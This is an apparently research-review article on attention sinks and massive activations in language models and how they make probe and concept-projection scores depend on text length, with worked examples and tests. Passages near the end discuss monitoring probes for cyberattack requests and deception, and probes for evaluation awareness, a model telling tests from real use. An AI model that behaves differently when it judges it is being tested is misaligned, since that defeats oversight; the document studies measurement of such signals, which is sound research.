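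The result for the replaced BOS token is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary test, in which nearly every token worked in Llama 3 8B. The models differ in size, and one test measured attention while the other measured activations. A token could have a massive activation and still attract little attention, which could be checked by measuring both in the same model. The best reading for now is that the first position is usually enough to produce a massive activation, and that a BOS token can become a sink elsewhere. A token's activation seems to grow large when early attention heads isolate the token from the rest of the text. The first position forces this isolation. Training may have made the BOS token attend mainly to itself wherever it appears, though this is a guess.

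Qwen models add no BOS token, so the sink is whatever token comes first. In Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest head gives this token an average attention weight of 1.00. Shi and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on inputs from several tasks and found that after layer 7 the first token's norm and direction were almost the same for all of them.

Some information about the first token survives, however. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in the first token, and recorded the output of heads that attend to the sink. In two heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction. That variation may itself be small, so these percentages don't contradict the near-constant activation in Qwen3-4B.

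At a given layer, a BOS token contributes exactly the same value to the raw projection score of every text. In a Qwen model, the first token's contribution is nearly the same for every text, and exactly the same if every prompt opens with the same chat-template token.

### Full stops, line breaks and other later sinks

In some models, later tokens also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models by where the values occur:

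| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| Only the first token | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| The first token, delimiters such as full stops and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Delimiters seem to become large in much the same way as the first token. Their embeddings line up with the learned weights of RMSNorm, so rescaling leaves them unusually large. In several early attention heads, each delimiter then attends mostly to itself, which isolates it much like the first token. The same fixed map turns it towards s, and the same feed-forward block amplifies it. After this step in Llama 2 7B, the large tokens all point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1.

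This matters for scores taken at the last token, because many texts end with a full stop. If a researcher scores plain texts in Llama 2 7B, the score for a one-sentence text comes from its first full stop, which has massive activations, while the score for a two-sentence text comes from its second full stop, which is an ordinary token. The two scores could differ greatly even if both texts express the concept equally. Adding the same ending to every text avoids the problem, unless the ending itself contains the first full stop or line break.

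Whether a longer text has more sinks depends on the model. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations, however long the text is. Llama 2 7B has at most two such tokens, even in texts of 4,096 tokens. Models like Mixtral have no fixed limit, since any comma or "and" might have massive activations.

Few tokens have massive activations in practice. Sun, Chen and colleagues often found fewer than 10 massive values among tens of millions. A text of 4,096 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each gives about 17 million values, and a token with massive activations typically has two, so this would mean no more than four such tokens. In Mixtral, they are mostly near the start of the text. This suggests that their number rises early in a text and then levels off, though counts at several lengths would be needed to settle the question. As the number of ordinary tokens keeps growing, the sinks'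 share of an average over all tokens shrinks, which creates a separate length trend.

### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, and researchers disagree about which causes the other. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations cause the sinks. The timing in Llama 2 7B is consistent with this, since the massive activations appear in layer 2 and attention concentrates on the same tokens from layer 3 onwards. Shi and colleagues also found sinks in the layer immediately after the jump in activation size.

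Sun, Chen and colleagues then set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at layer 2. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became infinite. Setting four values of median size to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts also changed almost nothing. These results show that a trained model depends on massive activations but not on their small variations. They are weaker evidence that massive activations cause sinks, because removing them changes the direction of the activation vector as well as its size.

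The first token attracts attention because of the direction of its activation. RMSNorm scales the activation down to a standard size, which preserves the massive coordinates and shrinks the others to nearly zero. All tokens with massive activations therefore enter the attention block as nearly the same vector. Their keys lie in only one or two dimensions, so the model can easily learn queries that match them. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the activation's size is not the direct cause. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has a much larger norm than other tokens in the residual stream, but its key has a smaller norm than theirs. It attracts attention because the angle between its key and later queries is small.

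Models can also form sinks without this mechanism. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and recorded the share of attention heads with a sink and the largest value in the residual stream:

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs rescaled as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
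| Bounded function instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Rescaling the block outputs made the massive activations much smaller but left almost all the sinks. Training only on distant positions removed most of the sinks, but the largest activation value grew 11-fold. Adding the gate, which lets the model reduce a head's output depending on the current activation, nearly eliminated both the sinks and the massive activations without raising perplexity.

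The gate's effect supports a common explanation of why sinks exist. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters when they removed the requirement that the weights add up to one.

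Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, reverse the usual causal order. Attention passes on a value vector from each token. During training, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token s is a sum over all later tokens t:

gradient at s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

Here a_ts is the attention from t to s, and g_t is the gradient of the attention output at t. If many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. RMSNorm scales gradients roughly in proportion to 1/‖h‖ during backpropagation, so a larger norm at the first token reduces the gradient it receives. Training would then produce massive activations in response to sinks.

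To test this, Chen and Yao trained models that shrink small value vectors further, which weakens the gradient through them but leaves the formula for the attention weights unchanged. The sinks remained, and the first token's norm fell, though not to an ordinary level. This fits their explanation, but the models had only 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that attention sinks and massive activations work together, with sinks limiting the mixing of information among ordinary tokens and massive activations limiting it between sinks and ordinary tokens. If massive activations are absent, removing the sink's value vector is enough to restore the sinks. In this account, a sink must pass on very little information, and a massive activation is one way to ensure that.

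These findings conflict less than they seem to. In a standard trained model, massive activations provide the constant key that the sinks use, so deleting them does great damage, but a model trained without them can form sinks in another way. It is less certain why standard training produces massive activations, and Chen and Yao's explanation still needs testing at a larger scale. For projection scores, it is safest to measure norms directly, because a token that attracts a lot of attention doesn't necessarily have a large norm.

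### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide further evidence that the large norm depends on normalisation. They made LayerNorm in pretrained GPT-2 models divide by a fixed average standard deviation instead of each activation's own. They changed one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the models along the way. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out text was only 0.025 higher than in a control fine-tuned with LayerNorm.

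The first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 through all layers of the new model. In the original model and the control, it grew from about 500 to 3,600. Yet the share of heads in which the first token received at least 30% of the attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. As in the models trained from scratch, most of the sinks remained without the large norm.

This makes sense if a large norm is harmless only because the next block divides it out. Without that division, a token with seven times the norm gives the next block an input seven times as large, so fine-tuning would tend to even out the norms. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty on uneven norms to stabilise training. That penalty could have produced the effect by itself, but they saw the same change in experiments without it.

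GPT-2 Medium also differs from the Llama models in where the growth happens. Its largest increase came from attention in layer 3 rather than a feed-forward block. The pattern of a sudden rise, a plateau and a late fall seems to be more general than the particular block that starts it.

### Which scores are exposed

A readout that includes the first token is exposed to massive activations in almost every layer of a standard pre-norm model. They last from layer 2 to layer 30 in Llama 2 7B, and from layer 7 to about layer 34 in Qwen3 8B. Researchers usually take projection scores within these ranges. Using the last layer instead doesn't reliably avoid the problem, since norms of 248 and 326 remain there in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral, respectively.

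The change in the score depends on a few coordinates of the concept direction v. If v is a unit vector with 4,096 equal entries, each entry is 1/64, or about 0.016, and a massive activation of 2,600 contributes about 41 to the score. An ordinary token with norm 40 and a cosine of 0.05 with v scores 2. If v is zero in the massive activation's coordinate, that activation contributes nothing. The entries of v in these coordinates may well be small when v is computed only from ordinary tokens, because the subtraction then includes no massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, a researcher can check this by looking at coordinates 1415 and 2533 of v.

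A last-token readout is much safer, as long as the last token isn't a full stop or line break with massive activations. The first token can influence the readout only through attention, which passes on the token's value vector rather than its large activation. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much smaller than those of other tokens.

The first token has a large activation norm in the GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Judging by the variants trained from scratch, models with gated attention or rescaled block outputs should be less affected. Gemma 2 also rescales its block outputs, but uneven learned weights could still let large values build up over many layers, so its first-token norm needs to be measured directly.

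## How the readout turns token norms into a length trend

As the number of tokens n in a text grows, the average score can rise, fall or stay level depending on the readout, even if all ordinary tokens have the same norm. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two common readouts, the last token's score and the mean of the tokens' scores, and a third with learned token weights. Other researchers take the maximum, and a running total over a conversation is a sum.

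We can compare the readouts with an invented example. The first token is an attention sink with norm 600 and a projection of 30 on the concept direction v. Every other token has norm 40, with a projection of 2 in neutral text and 3.2 in text that expresses the concept. The first token and the neutral tokens have the same cosine with v, 0.05, so their projections differ only because their norms do. The first token's norm is 15 times that of the other tokens, close to the ratio of 14 that Ruscio and colleagues reported.

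### The last token

With a last-token readout, every neutral text in the example scores 2 and every concept-bearing text scores 3.2, as long as the text has at least two tokens. The readout leaves out the first token, and ordinary tokens' norms seem roughly constant across a text in most models, so norms should contribute little to a length trend here.

The position part of the activation can still create a length trend, since it adds p_n·v to the score of a text with n tokens. Suppose μ·v is 2 and the position part adds 0.4 at position 10 and 0.1 at position 100. Neutral texts then score 2.4 on average at 10 tokens and 2.1 at 100. With another concept direction, the same model's scores could rise with length.

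The spread of last-token scores doesn't shrink in longer texts, because the score always comes from one token. If single-token projections have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example with norm 40, last-token scores do too, whether the text has 10 tokens or 1,000.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, shows a length effect at a single token. Its text encoder represents each caption by the activation at an end token. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* compares 400 captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise, so the image's vector plays much the same role as a concept direction. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity at the end token, but less than 1% with the mean over all tokens. Norms can't explain the end-token effect, since cosine similarity removes them. The paper attributes the effect to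 attention over a longer context but doesn't test this. CLIP also adds a learned vector for each position, and these vectors are another possible cause.

### The mean and the first token

Averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as averaging their activations and projecting the average onto v. If the first token has projection s and the others average a, then

mean score = (s + (n − 1)a) / n = a + (s − a)/n

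In the example, neutral text scores 2 + 28/n and concept-bearing text scores 3.2 + 26.8/n. If the first token's projection is −30 instead, the scores are 2 − 32/n and 3.2 − 33.2/n:

| First token's projection | Text | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Neutral | 4.80 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| 30 | Concept-bearing | 5.88 | 3.47 | 3.23 |
| −30 | Neutral | −1.20 | 1.68 | 1.97 |
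| −30 | Concept-bearing | −0.12 | 2.87 | 3.17 |

With a projection of 30, any neutral text of up to 19 tokens outranks a 100-token concept-bearing text. With a projection of −30, scores rise with length, and a 100-token neutral text outranks a 10-token concept-bearing one. In both cases, a concept-bearing text still scores higher than a neutral text of the same length, so a test on texts of equal length would not reveal the problem.

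The score is a straight line in 1/n with slope s − a, so it changes quickly with length for short texts and very little for long ones. In the first row, it drops by 1.4 between 10 and 20 tokens but by only 0.14 between 100 and 200. The trend vanishes if s equals a, which can happen even with a very large first token if v has small entries in that token's massive coordinates.

Any fixed block of tokens has a similar effect, even if their norms are ordinary. If a chat template adds 20 tokens with an average projection of 3 to every neutral text, and we leave out the first token, the template raises the mean by 0.67 for a text of 10 tokens and by 0.17 for a text of 100. Position effects at the start of a text also remain in the mean. If the position part adds 1 to each of the first 10 tokens and nothing afterwards, the mean over 100 tokens is 0.1 too high, while a last-token score at position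 100 is unaffected.

The choice of tokens determines whether the sink enters the average. The persona vectors method averages over the model's answer, which excludes the first token of the prompt. *Probing and Steering* pools over the tokens in a chosen "detection mask", and a mask that starts after the first token would also exclude it. In models where delimiters can also be sinks, the answer might still contain sinks. If their number grew in proportion to length, they would shift the mean by a constant amount and create no trend.

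### A diluted concept

The mean also falls with length if the concept occupies a fixed number of tokens. In the example without the first token, an otherwise neutral text with k concept-bearing tokens scores 2 + 1.2k/n. This decline correctly reflects the concept's smaller share of the text, and is a problem only if the researcher wants to know whether the concept occurs at all.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested how well scores track the amount of a concept. They trained linear classifiers to detect environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts, then mixed k sentences on a topic into paragraphs of 10 sentences. With mean activations, the rank correlation between score and k was 0.82 to 0.93 across four models and three topics, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever readout had worked best on single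 sentences. This is good evidence for the mean when texts have similar lengths. But because every paragraph in that comparison had 10 sentences, the number of topic sentences and their share rose together, so the test can't show which of the two the score would follow in texts of unequal length.

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B image captions and checked whether captions of similar images had similar activations. Activations averaged over 128 generated tokens matched the images better than those of any single token. Averaging over the prompt did no better than using one of its late tokens, probably because early prompt tokens can't attend to the words that follow. Averaging over a prompt may therefore add a length trend without adding information about the content. But they measured similarities between whole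 activations, and a score along one direction could behave differently.

### Short texts have more variable means

Now leave out all sinks and suppose that the projections of a text's tokens are independent draws from one distribution, with mean a and standard deviation τ. Their variances add, so the sum has variance nτ². Dividing by n gives

expected mean score = a

standard deviation of the mean score = τ/√n

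The average score therefore doesn't change with length, but short texts spread more widely around it. The shared-vector-plus-noise model in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* gives the same result, with a = μ·v. (The cosine between two averaged texts does rise with length in that model, because averaging also shrinks the part of the norm that comes from noise.)

A fixed threshold then produces more false alarms on short texts. If a is 2, τ is 0.8 and the means are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.25 at 10 tokens and 0.08 at 100. A threshold of 2.4 flags 5.7% of neutral 10-token texts and practically no neutral 100-token texts. A researcher who looks only at flagged texts might conclude that short texts express the concept more often, even though the average score is the same at every length.

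Independence is a strong assumption. Tokens in one text share a topic and a style, and attention carries information from each token to the later ones. If every pair of tokens has correlation r, the variance of the mean is

τ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With r = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.30 at 10 tokens and 0.20 at 100, and it never falls below 0.18. The threshold of 2.4 flags 9.5% of the short texts and 2.0% of the long ones. Correlation therefore reduces the difference in spread but causes more false alarms at both lengths. If only nearby tokens are correlated, the spread still falls as 1/√n in long texts, but it is larger than it would be without correlation.

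### The sum

A sum adds one term for every token, so its expected value is

s + (n − 1)a

In the example, neutral text of n tokens scores 28 + 2n, which is 48 at 10 tokens and 228 at 100. Concept-bearing text scores 26.8 + 3.2n, which is 58.8 and 346.8 at the same lengths. A 100-token neutral text therefore scores almost four times as much as a 10-token concept-bearing one. The first token shifts every sum by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the slope.

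The slope is a, the average projection of an ordinary token, so it depends on where the scale's zero is. Subtracting 2 from every token's projection would remove the trend for neutral text, and subtracting 3 would reverse it. Either subtraction would shift all mean scores equally and leave their trend unchanged. Even with a = 0, the standard deviation of a sum grows as τ√n if tokens are independent, so longer texts tend to have more extreme summed scores. Mean scores tend to be more extreme for shorter texts.

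A sum is reasonable for measuring how much of a concept a text contains in total. A longer text should then score higher, provided that neutral tokens contribute zero on average.

### The maximum

If the maximum includes the first token, whose projection is 30 in the example, the score is 30 for every text, so it has no length trend but also contains no information about the concept. A first token with a projection of −30 would never be the maximum, so it wouldn't affect the score. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop can also have massive activations, so a researcher who excludes only the first token might see the score jump once a text contains a full stop.

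Without sinks, the maximum rises with length because a longer text offers more chances of an unusually high value. Suppose again that the projections are independent, and also that they are normally distributed. The expected maximum is a + τm_n, where m_n is the expected largest of n standard normal draws. All n draws lie below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

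m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. There is no simple closed formula for general n, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation that is within 0.01 of the exact values below:

m_n ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

| Tokens | Expected largest standard normal draw | Neutral text (a = 2, τ = 0.8) | Concept-bearing text (a = 3.2, τ = 0.8) |
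|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.23 | 4.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.01 | 5.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.59 | 5.79 |

On average, a 1,000-token neutral text scores higher than a 10-token text that contains the concept. As length increases, m_n grows more and more slowly but never stops growing, and it reaches about 4.85 at 900,000 tokens. Correlated tokens slow this growth because they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, while a distribution with more extreme values than the normal speeds it up.

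Longer texts produce more false alarms even if token scores aren't normally distributed. If a neutral token's score exceeds the threshold with probability q, at least one token in a text of n independent neutral tokens exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1%, that is 1% at 10 tokens, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000.

### Means and maxima on very long prompts

The mean and the maximum fail in opposite ways on long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts and then tested prompts padded with code, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens for the harmless ones. A linear probe is a learned direction, so its score is a projection plus a constant. The other probes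 in the table first transform each activation with a small neural network and then score it with 20 sets of learned weights, called heads:

| Probe and readout | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| 20 heads trained with short windows, read with short windows | 0.5% | 1.0% | 11.37% | 5.19% |
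| 20 heads trained with short windows, read with maxima | 0.4% | 6.53% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| 20 heads trained and read with maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the readout, because Kramár and colleagues train both linear probes with a mean and change the readout only afterwards. Averaging over the surrounding code dilutes a harmful request until almost every long attack falls below the threshold. The probe finds nearly all of these attacks when it uses the maximum instead, but it also raises many more false alarms. Longer prompts have more tokens that could score high, but this is probably not the only reason for the false alarms. The added code might contain passages that resemble an attack, and very long prompts differ from the training data in other ways.

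The third row takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest one, a compromise between a mean and a maximum. If the weights are equal and the tokens are independent, each window's average has standard deviation τ/√10, so the highest average grows with length only about a third as fast as the plain maximum. In the example, a neutral text of 1,000 tokens would score at most about 2.8, compared with 4.59 for the plain maximum. The third and fourth rows fit this, since the false-alarm rate on long prompts is lower with windows than with maxima.

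An attention probe gives each token a learned weight, with the weights summing to one, but it can still fail on long inputs. After training on short prompts, it missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate for long attacks to 1.34% but took 22 times the resources.

Even so, a maximum can be the best readout for long texts of similar length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares methods for detecting false statements in long answers from three models, capped at 256 or 1,024 tokens. Max pooling had the highest average AUC (the chance that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative) in all six conditions. For Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points at the shorter limit to 12.1 at the longer one. The answers at the longer limit averaged 922 tokens, so most were probably close to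 the limit. When texts are nearly equal in length, the growth of the maximum with length raises all scores by about the same amount, so it hardly affects their ranking.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, as Hazenoot and colleagues do before giving the resulting vector to a classifier. If the coordinates vary independently between tokens with the same standard deviation σ, the projection of this vector onto v shifts by σm_n times the sum of v's entries. The score therefore rises with length if that sum is positive and falls if it is negative. In Hazenoot and colleagues' tests on single sentences, this readout was best for social and governance topics, and the last token was best for environmental ones.

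### The readouts compared

The table gives the trend for unrelated neutral texts. Here s is the first token's projection, and a and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the other tokens' projections. Every row except the first assumes that a is the same at every position. The statements about spread and about the maximum without sinks also assume that tokens are independent.

| Readout | What changes as n grows | Sign of the trend | Cause |
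|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | The average follows p_n·v; the spread stays about the same | Either, and it can reverse | Position part of the activation |
| Mean, with the first token | The average approaches a as (s − a)/n shrinks | Down if s > a, up if s < a | Dilution of the sink |
| Mean, without sinks | The average stays at a; the spread falls as τ/√n | None in the average | Variation between tokens averages out |
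| Sum | The average changes by a per token; the spread grows as τ√n | Same sign as a | Every token adds a term |
| Maximum, with a large positive sink | The score stays at s | None | The sink is the maximum in every text |
| Maximum, without sinks | The average grows as a + τm_n | Up | More chances of a high value |

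## Testing whether a score follows length, and why

Long texts often differ from short ones in topic and style, so a correlation between score and length in ordinary texts doesn't show what causes it. To separate the mechanisms, a researcher can change one factor at a time: the length of the text, the tokens in the readout, the norm or the direction.

### Cutting the same text at several lengths

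The simplest experiment changes the length of a text and little else. A researcher takes neutral passages of 1,000 tokens, cuts each one after 10, 30, 100 and 300 tokens, and scores every version. All versions of a passage share a topic and an author, and averaging over many unrelated passages evens out the effect of the particular words at each cut. Passages from the middle of documents are best, because otherwise titles and opening phrases would always fall at the first positions.

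This takes little computation because later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so one run over the full passage gives the activations for all the shorter versions. If a chat template or another fixed ending follows the text, each length needs its own run, because the ending moves to a new position.

The number of passages matters more. In the earlier example, the position part lowered the average last-token score by 0.3 between 10 and 100 tokens, while single-token scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. If a passage's scores at the two cuts are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.13. The drop is then about 1.9 standard errors with 50 passages, which could easily be chance, and about 5.9 with 500.

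The shape of the curve narrows down the cause. With a mean readout, for example, a straight line against 1/n suggests that the trend comes from the first token or another fixed block of tokens. If scores on neutral passages show no trend with length but scores on the researcher's own data do, the long and short texts in that data probably differ in content.

Most of these cuts fall mid-sentence, whereas real texts usually end with a full stop, so the test is worth repeating with cuts at sentence ends. This should reveal the jump between one sentence and two in Llama 2 7B.

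### Leaving out the first token

If the readout is a mean, a sum or a maximum, the researcher can recompute it from the same activations, leaving out the first token. In the earlier example, neutral text then has a mean score of 2 at every length. Any trend that remains has another source, such as the position part or a later token with massive activations.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that generate text, a single early token dominated the average activation. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity near 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, so the researchers excluded position 0.

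Deleting the BOS token from the input is a different experiment, and it may not remove the problem, because the next token can become the sink instead. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), an ordinary token moved to the start became a sink in all three models tested, though the strength of the sink varied by model.

Excluding the first token from the readout doesn't stop it from influencing later tokens through attention, and that influence is hard to remove cleanly. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the first token's activation with an average of activations from the middle of the same prompt. The part of the position signal that they attribute to the residual stream fell by 22% when they did this at one layer, but rose by 28% when they did it at every layer.

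### Comparing the raw score, the cosine and the norm

The same truncated passages can show whether a trend comes from the norm or the angle. For each length, the researcher records the raw score, the cosine score and the norm. Suppose the raw score rises from 2.0 at 20 tokens to 2.6 at 200, while the norm rises from 40 to 44. The cosine therefore rises from 0.050 to about 0.059. The larger norm at the old cosine would add 0.20 to the score, and the larger cosine at the old norm would add 0.36. The remaining 0.04 comes from the two changes together. Most of the trend is therefore a turn towards v, though position could have caused that turn instead of the concept.

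This arithmetic is exact for one activation. For a group of texts, the average score equals the average norm times the average cosine, plus the covariance of norm and cosine, so the average score can differ from the product of the other two averages. With a mean readout, the researcher should compute a cosine for each token before averaging, because the cosine of an averaged activation can change with length even when the per-token cosines do not.

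All three quantities are necessary. The cosine can show a trend that the raw score doesn't have, for example when the activation has a component orthogonal to v whose size changes with position. The angle can also change with position while the norm stays constant. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the outputs of second-layer attention correlate strongly with how many tokens the model has generated. Particular coordinates carried much of this signal, and scaling them changed the length of the model's output. If v has large entries in such coordinates, its cosine with the activation could vary with position even when norms are constant.

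These are the trends that each mechanism predicts for truncated neutral passages. "Cosine" and "norm" are averages over the tokens in the readout, except in the row on the maximum, where the cosine is the highest one:

| Mechanism | Raw score | Raw score without the first token | Cosine | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large first token in a mean | Straight line against 1/n | No trend | No trend if all tokens have similar cosines | Falls |
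| Ordinary norms grow along the text | Moves away from zero if the average cosine isn't zero | Same trend | No trend | Rises |
| Position part lies along v | Follows p_n·v | Same trend | Follows the raw score | Almost level |
| Position part at right angles to v grows | No trend | No trend | Moves towards zero | Rises |
| More tokens in a maximum | Rises, unless the first token is always the highest | Rises | Rises | No trend without sinks |
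| Long texts in the data have different content | No trend | No trend | No trend | No trend |

Combining the tests helps because a trend can depend on two conditions, so that removing either one removes the trend. In the invented example, the first token has the same cosine as neutral tokens but 15 times their norm. The mean score falls with length only if the readout includes the first token and uses raw projections. A researcher who tried only the cosine might blame norms in general, and one who only dropped the first token might blame its direction. Scoring with raw projections and with cosines, each with and without the first token, shows that the cause is that token's norm.

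Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a trend of this kind in steering, which adds a concept direction to a model's activations to change its output. With a common procedure, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. This apparent trend disappeared when they corrected any one of three choices: the use of raw activation units, the measure of success, or the fixed layer and strength.

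### Random directions as a null

A length trend along a concept direction may have nothing to do with the concept. A researcher can score the same texts with random unit vectors to see how large a trend the readout produces for arbitrary directions.

Suppose that v is equally likely to point anywhere in a space with d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to one, so each averages 1/d. The product of two different coordinates averages zero, because either sign is equally likely. For a fixed activation h, this gives

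average of (h·v)² = ‖h‖² / d

so the typical size of the projection is ‖h‖/√d. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.4. A first token of norm 600 therefore contributes typically ±11, compared with ±0.7 for an ordinary token of norm 40.

Averaging over n tokens divides the first token's contribution by n, leaving about ±1.1 at 10 tokens and ±0.1 at 100. The mean score shifts by about 1 between the two lengths, more than the typical projection of an ordinary token. Scores rise with length along about half of the random directions and fall along the other half, so a clear length trend is not evidence that a direction means anything.

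The trend averaged over many random directions is close to zero because the signs cancel, so the useful comparison is with the spread. Testing a thousand random directions takes only some extra dot products, and in this example about 95% of their scores would shift by less than 1.9 up or down. If the concept direction's score shifts by 1, its trend is no larger than that of a typical random direction. A shift of 4 would suggest that the concept direction itself encodes position or length, perhaps because the two sets of contrast prompts differed in length.

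Random directions show much smaller trends with a last-token readout. A position part of norm 4 typically shifts their scores by 0.07. In the earlier example, the same position part had a cosine of 0.1 with the concept direction and shifted its score by 0.4, more than five times as much.

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction calculated from activations will tend to favour the high-variance ones. It could therefore show a larger trend than a null of uniformly random directions without any special link to length. A second null avoids this by shuffling the labels of the contrast prompts and recomputing the mean difference. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used shuffled labels to check which individual neurons in a code model respond to elements of Python, such as the for loop. For all 31 elements in this check, the real response was at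 least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled responses.

To test for length, the researcher has to compare how scores trend with length on the real and shuffled directions. Checking that a shuffled direction fails to predict its shuffled labels isn't enough. Those labels have no relation to length, so the predictions would be at chance even if every score followed length closely.

### Published cases

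No published study appears to have correlated a raw concept projection with token count and then separated out the effect of the norm. Researchers have measured the mechanism well, but not how much it contributes to published scores. In several studies, however, an activation-based score or its labels varied with input length.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. They computed a mean-difference direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and scored each prompt by averaging the raw dot product over all its tokens. Among the 20 highest and 20 lowest activations, prompts classified as deployment tended to be slightly shorter. On their main test set, the direction had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for random directions, so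 length alone explains little of the result on that set. The random directions' average AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out length effects in individual directions, because trends with opposite signs could cancel out.

Length could matter more when Nguyen and colleagues apply the threshold from that set to other data. The threshold classified 37% of the prompts in one deception dataset, AI Liar, as tests, and 81% to 100% in three others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar looks more realistic because its entries are concise and resemble real situations. The BOS token could produce the same pattern. Low scores counted as tests, so a large positive projection at that token would make short prompts look more like deployment, while in long prompts the other tokens would dilute its effect. Scoring the prompts again without the BOS token would show whether this happened.

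A later study, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), found before training any probes that its benchmark prompts were much longer than its casual ones, with medians of 248 and 113 characters. The researchers therefore matched the two length distributions.

Labels can follow length even more closely. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared maths problems with factual questions in a small Qwen model. In the original data, token count alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994. After the groups were matched on length, token count's AUC fell to 0.66, while a last-token projection still reached 1.00. Length alone therefore can't explain the projection's success on the matched data. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.99, so the direction may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning.

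A length-only baseline takes little compute and can match a more complex method. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) instead removed length information from the activations. The study trained a probe to separate plausible research methods from specious ones, whose descriptions were systematically shorter. Length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.81. Removing the direction that best predicted length lowered the probe's average AUC on new subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79. This drop is hard to interpret, because the removed direction may also have carried information about the methods, and some length information may have remained elsewhere. *Rift* (2026) found a partial length effect in a different deception measure,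 based on the rank of a matrix of activations. Padding with filler tokens lowered the ratio of the measure's value for lies to its value for honest answers from 1.49 to 1.33, but the measure still separated them perfectly.

The measuring procedure can also add a length effect. When Wilam lengthened prompts, the readings changed for a median of 2.4% of an element's neurons, but for 49% with the for loop and 55% with Python's "with" statement. Part of the change arose because each reading was relative to a neuron's usual activity in the same fifth of a prompt, and adding text could move the same word into a different fifth.

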